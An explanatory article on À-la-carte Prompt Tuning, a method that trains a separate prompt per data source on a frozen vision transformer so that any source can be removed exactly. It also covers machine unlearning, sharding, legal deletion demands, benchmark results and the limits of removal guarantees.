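# À-la-carte Prompt Tuning: combining and removing data sources in a trained model

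## Why a data source may have to be removed from a trained model

À-la-carte Prompt Tuning (APT) is a way to train an image classifier on several bodies of data, or data sources, so that its operator can later remove any one of them. Bowman, Achille and colleagues introduced it in *À-la-carte Prompt Tuning (APT)* (2023) at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. All seven authors worked at AWS AI Labs, an Amazon research group, and Benjamin Bowman was also at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The method starts from a large pretrained network, the backbone, and leaves it unchanged. For each data source, the operator trains a small separate set of vectors called a prompt, which is unrelated to the text people type into chatbots. The operator can then remove a source from the model by deleting its prompt.

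Suppose a museum, a picture agency and a birdwatching club supply photographs for a bird classifier. The agency's licence excludes one of the operator's customers, so that customer needs a model trained only on the museum's and the club's pictures, while the others can use a model trained on all three sources. A year later the club withdraws. The restricted customer now needs a model trained only on the museum's pictures, and the others need one trained on the museum's and the agency's. These two fairly ordinary events mean that the operator has needed four different models for three sources.

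The club may have a contract that lets it leave, but the law may also require removal. European and Californian law give people a right to have their personal data erased, although *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a law review article, points out that legislators wrote such rights with databases in mind, so it is uncertain how they apply to trained models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has repeatedly ordered companies since 2019 to delete any model that came "in whole or in part" from unlawfully obtained data. In April 2026 the facial-recognition company Clarifai said that it had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, along with the models it had trained on them. *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this followed an FTC settlement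 with OkCupid and that Clarifai itself was not accused of wrongdoing.

### Why deleting the files is not enough

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The training program feeds it a small batch of examples, measures the error, changes the weights slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next batch. The network no longer uses the examples once training ends, so deleting them does not change its weights.

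The operator also can't subtract the club's contribution from the trained weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that each update builds on all the updates before it. If the club's herons changed the weights in the first hour of training, the museum's pictures in the second hour changed them differently than they would have without the herons. Randomness makes the club's contribution harder to isolate, since the training program picks the batches at random and a network can settle into many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. Bourtoule and colleagues knew of no efficient way to measure how a single example had affected the weights of a deep network.

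A trained model can retain some of its training data word for word. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in which Google researchers extracted over 10,000 verbatim training examples from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Although a bird classifier does not output pictures, it keeps whatever skill at recognising herons it gained from the club's data.

The sure way to remove a data source is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. This may take only an afternoon for a small classifier, but Wilf-Townsend quotes estimates of about $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. An operator with many data owners would have to pay for training again at each withdrawal. Saving copies of the weights during training helps only if the withdrawn data came late in the run. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) add in *AI model disgorgement* that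 a retrained model can behave differently enough from the old one, even when the data are the same, to disrupt what customers have built around it.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the result of retraining a model without the removed data, using less computation than full retraining. Two training runs on the same pictures end with different weights, so an unlearned model has to be compared with the distribution of models that retraining could have produced rather than with a single correct model.

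Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, a follow-up to APT by an overlapping group, build their definition on that distribution. Let A be the training algorithm, G the training data together with its division into parts, and G′ the same data after the removal. A(G) is then the trained model, which is random because training is. An unlearning procedure U takes this model and the reduced data and returns a new model. The unlearning is exact if

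P( U(A(G), G′) ∈ Θ ) = P( A(G′) ∈ Θ ) for every event Θ.

An event is any set of possible models, such as all those that label a certain photograph a heron. If 30% of the models trained without the club's pictures would give it that label, then 30% of the models produced by the unlearning procedure must do so too, and the same must hold for every other set of models. Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the equation, since U can ignore the old model and return A(G′), but it is hard to satisfy it with less computation than retraining.

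A model can still label a picture correctly after exactly unlearning it. Achille and colleagues use the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. After forgetting one picture of a dog, the network should give the label that a model trained without the picture would give, which will often be "dog". Forcing it to do badly on the picture can make the picture easier for an attacker to notice. Inspecting the weights cannot confirm that unlearning was exact, because different datasets can lead to the same weights and the same dataset can lead to different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore base their guarantee on the training procedure.

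Approximate unlearning does not require the resulting model to match one retrained without the removed data. The operator keeps the trained network and edits its weights, using an estimate of how much the removed examples changed them. This estimate can be exact for some simple models, such as ridge regression, a form of linear regression. For deep networks it is not exact, so some of the removed information may survive the edit, and many methods add random noise to the weights to mask it. The data owner gets a guarantee that, with high probability, the information left in the weights is below some bound. According to Achille and colleagues, a quick, crude estimate needs more noise, which reduces accuracy. Dukler and colleagues add that the guarantee weakens with each removal request, until the operator has to retrain.

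This may be good enough for a few pictures. But the approach relies on the removed data having had little influence on the model, which is doubtful for a club that supplied a third of the training set.

### Splitting the data before training

The alternative is to keep the club's influence from spreading through the whole model. The standard method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed. The operator splits the training set into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between them. The basic version combines the models' predictions for a new image by majority vote. APT and a refinement of SISA instead average the predicted probabilities, which preserves information about each model's second- and third-ranked labels.

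To remove one picture, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, the other 19 models were not trained on that picture and can stay unchanged, so a single request takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Slicing saves a little more. The operator trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and stores the weights before adding each new slice, so retraining can restart just before the slice that contained the picture.

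How well sharding works depends heavily on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues retrained 4.63 times faster than from scratch on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes of objects, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, even when an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the model's five best guesses. A model trained on only a twentieth of a hard dataset has few examples of each class to learn from. Starting from a pretrained network, as APT does, reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about two points. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many removal requests as shards.

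SISA's default split is random, which suits requests to remove single pictures scattered through the data. Splitting by owner makes more sense for the club. If one shard holds all of the club's pictures and nothing else, the operator can remove them without retraining by deleting that shard's model and combining the rest. Achille and colleagues warn that this can work poorly if a source has too little variety to train a strong model, because averaging biased models may not correct their biases.

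### Planning for removal

Achille and colleagues call this family of methods compartmentalization. They place it in a taxonomy of "model disgorgement", their term for reducing or eliminating the effects of improperly used data on a model. The taxonomy covers five methods:

| Method | When the operator acts | Is removal certain? | What the guarantee rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | After training (reactive) | Yes (deterministic) | How the operator builds the model (structural) |
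| Forgetting or unlearning | After training (reactive) | Only probable (probabilistic) | Measuring or calculating what is left (empirical) |
| Compartmentalization | Before training, to make later removal easy (proactive) | Yes (deterministic) | How the operator builds the model (structural) |
| Dataset emulation | Before training, to make later removal unnecessary (preemptive) | Yes (deterministic) | How the operator builds the model (structural) |
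| Differential privacy | During training, to make later removal unnecessary (preemptive) | Only probable (probabilistic) | Measuring or calculating what is left (empirical) |

Compartmentalization is deterministic because the removed data have no influence on what remains. It is structural because this follows from how the operator built the model, so there is no need to measure leftover traces. It is proactive because the operator has to prepare for removal before training. Here, "forgetting or unlearning" means only approximate methods that edit the model's weights.

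The preemptive methods are meant to leave nothing to remove. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no individual example has more than a slight effect on the model. But this guarantee weakens as the group of examples grows, and can become meaningless for a whole data source. Dataset emulation replaces the original data with synthetic data that resemble them only in general ways. In a test by Achille and colleagues on photographs of flowers, a classifier trained on the synthetic data reached 52% accuracy, compared with 96% for one trained on the originals. Compartmentalization seems the best of the five methods for removing a whole source at once, but the operator has to set it up before training.

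In the 2024 PNAS article, Stefano Soatto, the last-named author of the APT paper, and his colleagues Alessandro Achille, Michael Kearns and Carson Klingenberg argue that even the most careful curation will miss things in datasets as large as today's, so it may be worth preparing for later removals when training a model. Soatto, then a vice president of AWS AI Labs and a UCLA professor, made the same case in an interview with Semafor. Quach (2024), in *'Disgorgement'*, quotes him as saying that developers need "to be able to plan ahead" for mistakes in their data, and that "it's not just a matter of masking the result". A filter that blocks certain outputs doesn't change the model's weights, and Soatto wants the information removed from the model itself.

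Quach reported that, as of May 2024, Amazon had not applied the methods to any commercial model. In the same interview, Soatto called the research "still early days". This appears to be Soatto's latest public statement on the subject, so the situation may have changed since.

### The à-la-carte problem

Unlearning can remove the data of a club that leaves, but it does not help the customer who may not use the agency's pictures, because the service must exclude the agency's data for that customer while keeping it for everyone else. Bowman and colleagues combine the two demands in one problem, which they call à-la-carte learning. Let D = {D₁, …, Dₙ} be the pool of data sources. A user submits an image x and a subset S of the pool, and the service returns an output f(x, S) that must not depend on any source outside S.

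In the bird example, the restricted customer's S is {museum, club}. When the club withdraws, it is removed from every customer's S, so withdrawal is a special case of the same requirement. A service could meet the requirement by ignoring all the data, so Bowman and colleagues also want accuracy close to that of the "paragon", a model trained on everything in S together, without much extra time for training or use.

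An operator could train the paragon for every possible subset of the sources in advance. Each user would then get the best model that their rights allow, and after a withdrawal the operator would delete every model that used the source. However, n sources have 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one, so ten sources give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Each further source doubles the total, so adding a twenty-first would mean training about a million more models.

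The other obvious solution is to train one full model per source and average the predictions of those in S. Twenty sources then need only twenty training runs, each on its own data. But the operator has to store twenty complete networks, and each image from a user with rights to all the sources must pass through every network, which takes about twenty times the computation of a single model. The combined model may also be less accurate than the paragon, because none of its networks was trained on two sources together. Like this approach, APT trains a separate part for each source, but each part is only a very small prompt, and all the sources share one frozen backbone.

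## Training one prompt per source and combining the prompts

APT's backbone is a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Bowman and colleagues used ViT-B/16, a widely available model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of photographs in about 21,000 categories. The network takes a picture 384 pixels wide and high and cuts it into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in 24 rows of 24. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. An additional token, the class token, starts with the same values for every picture. After the last layer, a classifier head (a single linear layer) converts the class token into a probability for each label.

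The tokens pass through 12 layers, and attention is the step in each layer that moves information between them. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It then scores the token's query against the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token. One token "attends to" another if it can receive the other's value in this way. In a photograph of a heron, the token for part of the beak can attend to the tokens for the legs, and after a few layers it may hold information about the whole bird.

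This lets an operator adapt a transformer without changing its weights. The operator adds an extra token to the sequence. That token also attends to the picture, and its starting values can be trained so that it picks up the information a new task needs. The simplest prompt is a single trained token of this kind.

### The procedure

1. The operator freezes the backbone and discards its original classifier head.
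2. For each source Dᵢ, the operator trains a prompt p⁽ⁱ⁾ and a new classifier head, headᵢ, on that source alone. The prompt includes some extra vectors called memory tokens (more on these below).
3. The operator stores each prompt with its head.
4. When a user submits an image x and a selection of sources S, the service loads the prompts for S and adds them to the image's tokens.
5. Each head turns the final value of its own prompt token into a probability for every label, and the service averages these probabilities.

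The training in step 2 minimises the loss

L(p⁽ⁱ⁾, headᵢ) = Σ ℓ( f(x; p⁽ⁱ⁾), y ), summed over all pairs (x, y) in Dᵢ.

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, f(x; p⁽ⁱ⁾) the model's prediction, and ℓ the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The sum includes only pictures from Dᵢ, and training changes only p⁽ⁱ⁾ and headᵢ.

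The training runs share only the frozen backbone, so they can happen on different machines and years apart. The birdwatching club could train its prompt on its own computer and send the operator only the prompt and head, not the photographs.

The combined prediction in step 5 is

ŷ(x, S) = (1/|S|) Σ ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, summed over the sources i in S, with ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ = softmax( headᵢ(p⁽ⁱ⁾ at the last layer) ).

The softmax function turns the head's scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the museum's prompt gives "heron" a probability of 0.6 and the club's gives it 0.9, the combined model averages them to get 0.75. A source doesn't have to contain every class, though one without herons will presumably lower the average for herons.

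### Why the prompts need a mask

Concatenating the prompts, the obvious way to carry out step 4, means putting them all in one sequence with the image tokens and letting every token attend to every other. The result would depend only on the selected sources, as à-la-carte learning requires, but it can be inaccurate. The operator trained the museum's prompt in a sequence that held no other prompt. When the club's prompt is added, the image tokens attend to it and change, and the museum's prompt then attends to both the changed image tokens and the club's prompt. Its head therefore receives values unlike any it received in training. Bowman and colleagues suspect that this interference makes concatenation inaccurate.

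An earlier experiment at Google supports them. Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning Image Transformers using Learnable Memory*, trained separate sets of tokens for four datasets and then added them to one network, one set at a time. Accuracy on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, fell from 50.0% to 28.1% when they added the tokens for a second dataset, and to 17.3% with all four. Their remedy was a mask, a fixed rule about which tokens may attend to which. APT adopts the same mask under the name of structured attention. For three sources it looks like this:

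| | Image tokens | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Image tokens attend to** | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Prompt 1 attends to** | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| **Prompt 2 attends to** | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| **Prompt 3 attends to** | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

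In the top row, the image tokens, including the class token, attend only to each other. The prompts can't change them, so they have the same values in every layer as they would in the backbone without prompts.

In the row below, prompt 1 attends to the image tokens, to itself and to its own memory tokens. Nothing in that row depends on another source, so prompt 1's final value and its head's prediction are the same whether it is alone or one of twenty. The argument that a source can be removed cleanly depends on this property. The rows for prompts 2 and 3 follow the same pattern with their own memory tokens.

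The memory tokens have columns but no rows, because they attend to nothing. They are learned vectors, and each prompt has a separate set for each layer. The network discards each set after that layer uses it.

The mask prevents a prompt from altering how the backbone processes the image, so the prompt can only gather information from tokens it cannot influence. Memory tokens compensate by adding learned material to the information the prompt gathers at every layer, which gives training another way to steer the prompt. Bowman and colleagues use five per layer. When they trained one unmasked prompt on each of seven whole datasets, average accuracy was 83.4% without memory tokens and 87.0% with them, compared with 88.7% for fine-tuning the entire network. Training only the network's bias terms and head reached 89.4%, so prompts are not the most accurate way to adapt a backbone without training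 all of it. But new bias terms change the image tokens, so every source would need its own pass through the network.

The mask itself reduces accuracy slightly. Sandler and colleagues found that it lowered the score on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, from 91.1% to 88.7%, and the scores on three other datasets by 0.5 or 0.6 points. But it let them combine the masked models with no further loss.

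### A test with two shards

Bowman and colleagues tested APT on seven image datasets. They call five of these in-domain because the images resemble those in ImageNet-21k: MIT-67 (indoor scenes), Cub-200 (birds), Caltech-256 (assorted objects), Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers. The two out-of-domain datasets, FGVC-Aircrafts and Stanford Cars, involve distinguishing between models of aircraft or car. In the simplest experiment, they split each training set at random into two equal shards, trained a prompt on each, and combined the two prompts in three ways. "Parameter averaging" in the table means taking the mean of the two prompts and of the two heads, number by number, and using the result as a single prompt and head.

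| Dataset | Paragon | APT | Concatenation | Parameter averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.1% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 96.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 91.7% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 87.9% |
| Cub-200 | 86.6% | 87.8% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| MIT-67 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 81.2% | 70.7% | 60.3% | 26.1% |
| FGVC-Aircrafts | 71.0% | 61.1% | 56.5% | 16.7% |

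Concatenation hurts accuracy less here than in the Google experiment, probably because both prompts learned the same task. It slightly outperforms APT on Oxford Pets (93.8% against 93.1%) and ties with it on Caltech-256. But it trails APT by almost 15 points on Oxford Flowers and more than 10 on Stanford Cars, and an operator could not easily tell in advance which combinations of sources would perform poorly.

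Parameter averaging fails much more severely on the out-of-domain datasets. Two training runs can produce different prompts that work about equally well, and there is no reason to expect their average to work.

APT beats the paragon on Cub-200 and Oxford Flowers, which Bowman and colleagues attribute to the regularising effect of averaging several predictors. On Aircrafts and Cars it trails by about 10 points, and the gap grows with more shards. The split may not explain the whole gap, since the paragon had no mask and trained for 150 passes through the data, compared with 80 for each APT prompt. Random halves of one dataset are also an easy case, because separate sources, such as a museum's photographs and a club's, will differ in ways that aren't random.

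### What an extra source costs

The amount of computation in attention depends on how many pairs of tokens the network compares. Bowman and colleagues give it as proportional to N² + (N + m)·|S| for each layer, where N is the number of patches, m the number of memory tokens per prompt and |S| the number of selected sources. The figures below are calculated from that formula, not measured running times. With N = 576, the backbone needs 576² = 331,776 comparisons. With m = 5, each prompt adds 581. Twenty prompts therefore add 11,620 comparisons, or about 3.5%, while twenty separate full models would multiply all the computation by twenty. The rest of a layer's computation grows roughly with the number of tokens, so adding twenty prompt tokens to 577 also increases it by about 3.5%.

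The mask also keeps an image's tokens the same for every customer, so the service can run the backbone once per image and reuse the result, even for customers with different access rights.

Each source also adds little storage. A prompt has one input token and five memory tokens in each of 12 layers, for a total of 61 vectors of 768 numbers. These 46,848 parameters are less than 0.06% of the backbone's roughly 86 million. Each source also needs a classifier head with 769 parameters per class, so the head is larger than the prompt beyond about 60 classes. For the 196 classes of Stanford Cars, the head has 150,724 parameters, more than three times as many as the prompt. Twenty prompts with heads of that size would have about 4 million parameters in total, or 4.6% of one backbone.

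### Voting and weighting

Bowman and colleagues compared averaging with majority vote on the same seven datasets, using between 2 and 50 shards. Averaging was better by a mean of 1.6 to 3.8 points and was worse only once, by 0.1 points on Oxford Pets with 15 shards. Its advantage was largest with two shards, which isn't surprising, since a majority vote ties whenever two predictions differ.

Plain averaging gives every source the same say about every picture. If the club photographed only waterbirds, its prompt should arguably count for more on a heron than on a sparrow. A variant called APT-W does this by distance:

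- **Before use:** the operator runs all the pictures of a source through the frozen backbone and collects the final class tokens. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these into 20 groups, and the operator stores the centre of each group as a prototype of the source.
- **For a new picture:** the service measures the distance dᵢ from the picture's class token to the nearest prototype of each selected source i. It then computes the weights w = softmax(−0.1·d) and multiplies each head's raw scores by its source's weight before combining them.

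With these settings, a source 10 units closer than another gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. A source's prototypes depend only on its own pictures and the frozen backbone, so APT-W still keeps the sources separate.

### Results on continual-learning benchmarks

Adding prompts one after another is also a form of continual learning, in which a model learns from data that arrive in stages and should retain what it learned earlier. Bowman and colleagues tested APT on two standard continual learning benchmarks. Split CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, introduced in ten stages of ten. CORe50 has the same 50 objects in 11 settings, eight for training and three for testing. The team took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers and reduced their own images to 224 pixels for a fairer comparison.

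On Split CIFAR-100, APT reached 83.63% and APT-W 85.21%. Only APT-W beat the strongest competitor, L2P, which learns to pick prompts from a shared pool for each picture and reached 83.83%. On CORe50, APT beat the best competitor, S-liPrompts, without weighting, by 90.89% to 89.06%, and APT-W added only 0.25 points. Weighting may matter more on Split CIFAR-100 because each stage has different classes. The service therefore cannot average the heads and instead takes the highest score across all of them. A head trained on only ten classes will still score one of them highly when the picture shows something else, and the weights help to suppress that score.

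Other methods have since surpassed these results. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) lists a best final accuracy of 92.00% on Split CIFAR-100 in ten stages, close to the 93.56% from training on all the classes together. It also used a ViT-B backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached 89.67% by adding a better classifier to an older prompt method, using a backbone pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1K.

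Many of the leading methods keep training the shared backbone at every stage, which mixes the sources, so an operator could no longer remove one by deleting a part. This doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In the same 2026 comparison, a frozen backbone reached 91.28% with a classifier calculated from the mean and spread of each class's features. An operator could probably store these statistics separately for each source, so keeping sources apart no longer seems to require accuracy as low as APT-W's on this benchmark.

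The results on CORe50 are harder to interpret. *Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.57% for its own method and 94.47% for DUCT, which merges what it learns in different settings into a single network. The experiment used the same split into eight and three settings but a different backbone, CLIP, and did not test APT. L2P scored 87.87% in this experiment and 78.33% in the 2023 comparison, so a lead of about three points over APT-W is weak evidence that either method is better.

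*Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (Oh, Kong and Shin, 2026) suggests that a better way of choosing between sources would not help much. It studies methods that train a separate small module, or expert, for each domain and send every picture to just one of them. Choosing the expert with a simple distance rule, somewhat like the one in APT-W, lowered accuracy by less than 2.7 points compared with always choosing the expert for the picture's own domain. Most of the errors came from the experts themselves. The paper improves the experts with adapters that modify the image tokens in the later layers, which APT's mask prevents.

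Each of their experts starts from the one before it, so it carries traces of earlier domains and is not isolated. But starting every expert afresh lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points under the same distance rule, so a version that keeps the sources apart may be feasible. They used benchmarks other than CORe50, so their accuracies can't be compared directly with APT's.

Anyone who wants to run these comparisons with APT will probably have to write the program first, because there appears to be no official code release. Bowman and colleagues said in their supplement that they planned to release the source code with the preprint, but the official CVPR page links only to the paper, the supplement and a citation, and Amazon's page for the paper has no code either. The supplement does give the learning rates, the number of training passes and the weighting scheme, which should be enough for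 a reimplementation.

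## Removing a source, limiting a user's access, and checking that removal is exact

To remove a whole source, the operator deletes the prompt trained on it with its memory tokens, the classifier head and, in the weighted variant APT-W, the source's prototypes, along with any backup copies. Nothing needs retraining, and the service averages the predictions of the remaining prompts.

Suppose the three prompts in the bird example give these probabilities for a photograph of a heron (the numbers are invented):

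| | Heron | Egret | Stork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum's prompt | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Agency's prompt | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| Club's prompt | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Average of all three | 0.550 | 0.383 | 0.067 |
| Average without the club | 0.375 | 0.550 | 0.075 |
| Average without the agency | 0.750 | 0.175 | 0.075 |

With all three sources, the model predicts "heron". After the club withdraws, the model wrongly predicts "egret", although the museum's and the agency's own predictions haven't changed. The removal may still have worked, because a service that had never had the club's pictures could make the same mistake.

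The last row shows what the customer without rights to the agency's pictures gets. To limit a user's access, the service loads only the prompts that the user is entitled to, and the agency's prompt stays on the server for everyone else. The operator must select the prompts using its own record of each user's rights, because accepting whatever sources a user names would not restrict access. Bowman and colleagues point out that users can also drop a source to improve accuracy, since data that help one user may hurt another.

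### Removing a single picture

Removing one picture takes some retraining. The bird dataset Cub-200 has 5,994 training pictures, so if the operator splits it at random into 20 shards, each holds about 300. When a photographer asks for one picture to be removed:

1. The service immediately stops using the prompt of the shard that held the picture, and answers with the other 19.
2. The operator deletes the picture, then trains a new prompt and head from a fresh start on the 299 or so pictures left in the shard.
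3. With APT-W, the operator also recalculates the shard's prototypes, because the picture helped to determine the old ones.
4. The service adds the new prompt to the other 19.

With 80 passes through the data, the training program processes about 24,000 pictures, compared with about 480,000 for retraining all 20 prompts. Continuing to train the old prompt without the picture would be quicker still, but it isn't guaranteed to erase the picture's influence on the prompt's values.

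The saving shrinks when removal requests arrive in batches. Ten randomly chosen pictures fall into about eight of the 20 shards on average, so the operator has to retrain the prompts for those shards, and only about 12 prompts can serve users in the meantime.

### Deleting shards one at a time

To test how long a service can go without retraining, Bowman and colleagues started with 20 random shards and deleted them one by one. After ten deletions, half of the training data was gone, but error had risen by about five percentage points or less on most of the datasets. An operator could therefore let a fair number of removals accumulate before retraining. Adding a source is the reverse of removing one, so the same results show how accuracy grows as sources are added.

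Real withdrawals may well harm the model more than this, since the club may be the only source with pictures of owls. People also don't choose at random whether to withdraw. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a guild of romance authors who vote to withdraw their books together. In its simulations, requesters who picked examples by Shapley value, a measure of how much each example contributes to a model's performance, damaged image classifiers clearly more than random requesters did.

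### Why removal is exact

The deletion test measures what removal costs in accuracy. Whether the removal is exact depends on how the operator trained the prompts. Write A(Dᵢ, rᵢ) for the prompt and head that result from training on source Dᵢ, where rᵢ stands for the random numbers used in that run, such as the starting values and the order of the pictures. The trained model is the collection

{ A(D₁, r₁), …, A(Dₙ, rₙ) }.

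Deleting source k leaves every A(Dᵢ, rᵢ) with i ≠ k unchanged. An operator who had never had Dₖ would have run the same program on the same remaining sources, with different random numbers drawn from the same distribution. The two collections therefore have the same distribution, as exact unlearning requires. To remove a single picture, the operator replaces A(Dₖ, rₖ) with the result of a fresh run on Dₖ without that picture, and the same reasoning applies. Dukler and colleagues use this approach for any ensemble of independently trained adapters, and according to Achille and colleagues, the guarantee holds however the operator splits the data.

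Deletion would be just as exact without structured attention, the mask that stops prompts from attending to each other, because each remaining prompt would still come from a training run that never used Dₖ. The mask keeps each prompt's output the same when other prompts are added or removed. Without it, deleting the club's prompt could also have changed the museum's and the agency's rows in the table, and the operator would have had to check whether the remaining prompts still worked together.

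### What breaks the guarantee

The argument assumes that the removed data influenced one training run and nothing else. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting the weights, so the operator has to check the training records for several problems:

- The backbone's pretraining data may include the source. Deleting a prompt does not change the frozen backbone, so anything the backbone learned from the club's pictures stays. This is a real risk with a downloaded backbone if the club had also posted its pictures online.
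- Another source may hold copies. If a photographer gave the same picture to the museum and the club, two prompts depend on it. The museum may be entitled to keep its copy when the club leaves, but if the photographer asks for the picture to be erased, the operator probably has to retrain both prompts.
- The operator may have used the data to choose settings or shard boundaries. Suppose the operator tries five learning rates on the whole pool and keeps the best. Every prompt then depends slightly on every source. Bowman and colleagues did not search for the best learning rates for APT, which avoids this particular leak. An operator who does want to search can use data that nobody will ask to remove.
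- One owner's data may be in every shard. If the club's 300 pictures are scattered at random over 20 shards, almost certainly none of the shards is free of them. Achille and colleagues note that the operator then has to retrain from scratch. The removal can still be exact, but sharding has saved nothing.
- People may base their requests on the model's earlier outputs.

The last problem is that the proof treats the random numbers rᵢ as unrelated to the choice of what to remove, but people often decide after seeing what a model does. Researchers call such removal requests adaptive. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, a woman tries a new language model and decides to leave her data in. Weeks later, after several updates, the model starts repeating her personal information, and she asks for her data to be removed.

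*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which the guarantee fails badly. A dataset contains two copies of each example. The operator splits it at random into three shards and trains a model on each. Each model simply memorises its shard, giving the correct label for examples in it and a blank for all others. The three models vote on each label. For about two thirds of the examples, the copies are in different shards, and the correct label wins by two votes to one. For the rest, both copies are in the same shard, and two blanks outvote the correct label.

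Suppose people ask to remove exactly the examples that the ensemble labels correctly. After they are removed, the ensemble gets every remaining example wrong. Full retraining on a new random split of the remaining examples would again get about two thirds of them right. None of the three models retains anything from the removed examples, but the ensemble is still very different from a retrained one because the removal requests depended on the original random split.

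The same thing happened with neural networks when Gupta and colleagues used the outputs of publicly released shard models to choose what to delete. On three standard image datasets, the resulting ensembles differed measurably from those that retraining would produce. Their remedy is a form of differential privacy that hides the random choices made during training rather than the data. In the experiments, modest amounts of noise made the difference undetectable, with a modest loss of accuracy. Their theorems require much more noise, and they concede that the bounds will not be useful in most realistic settings.

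The danger seems smaller for APT when each owner has a separate prompt, since there is no random split to exploit. Even so, if the agency leaves only because the model mislabelled a certain heron, the surviving prompts are more likely to mislabel that heron than freshly trained ones would be. Gupta and colleagues note that adaptive requests do not affect deterministic methods. If an operator fixes the random numbers for each source in advance and the hardware gives repeatable results, retraining would reproduce the surviving prompts exactly, so the operator should be safe. Dukler and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of sharded methods does not cover adaptive requests, but according to Cianfarani and Cohen, definitions that omit such requests are still popular.

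### What an exact removal can still reveal

Even after an exact removal, a model may produce outputs that resemble the removed data. Achille and colleagues give the example of a sentence that is the likely answer to a question whether or not it was in the training data. Blocking such outputs would reveal more about the removed data, much as making a model err on a forgotten picture can expose that picture.

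Exact removal also applies only to the new model, and someone may have kept outputs from the old one. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that comparing the two models' outputs can reveal that a particular example was in the original training data and was later removed. For one decision tree, this comparison scored 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a standard test on the old model alone did little better than guessing. For language models, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that an attacker with access to the versions before and after an exact removal could extract significantly more of the removed text than with the old version alone.

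Plain averaging makes the comparison especially easy. A user who saved both answers about the heron, and knows how many prompts contributed to each, can calculate 3 × 0.550 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.900, which is exactly the probability that the deleted club prompt gave. This recovers part of the deleted prompt's behaviour, but none of the club's pictures. Chen and colleagues found three effective defences: publishing only the predicted label, differential privacy, and temperature scaling, which makes the published probabilities more or less extreme. Publishing only the highest probabilities did not help.

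### Related methods and the data they cover

*LMEraser* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the backbone frozen and confines private data to prompts. It sorts the private pictures into clusters of similar ones and trains a prompt and a head on each cluster. The prompt is a learned border, 30 pixels wide, around the picture. To remove a picture, the operator retrains the prompt and head of its cluster, which took 12 to 214 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

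LMEraser's guarantee covers only the private data. Xu and colleagues pretrain the backbone on public data and assume nobody will ask to remove any of it. This assumption is doubtful, since Achille and colleagues count personal details that people posted on the open internet as data that may have to be removed. The clusters are another weak point, because LMEraser sets their boundaries using a random sample of the private pictures. If someone withdraws a sampled picture, the operator has to redo the clustering, which may move other pictures to different clusters.

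*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduced S3T, which has a similar limit. Its guarantee covers the private data used to fine-tune a pretrained model, but not the pretraining data. S3T is meant to keep the service running while removals accumulate. Like SISA, it divides each shard into slices. It trains small adapters in one layer of the network on the first slice, then adapters in the next layer on the first two slices, and so on. When someone withdraws data from the third slice, the operator switches off the adapters trained at that stage and later, and keeps using the rest.

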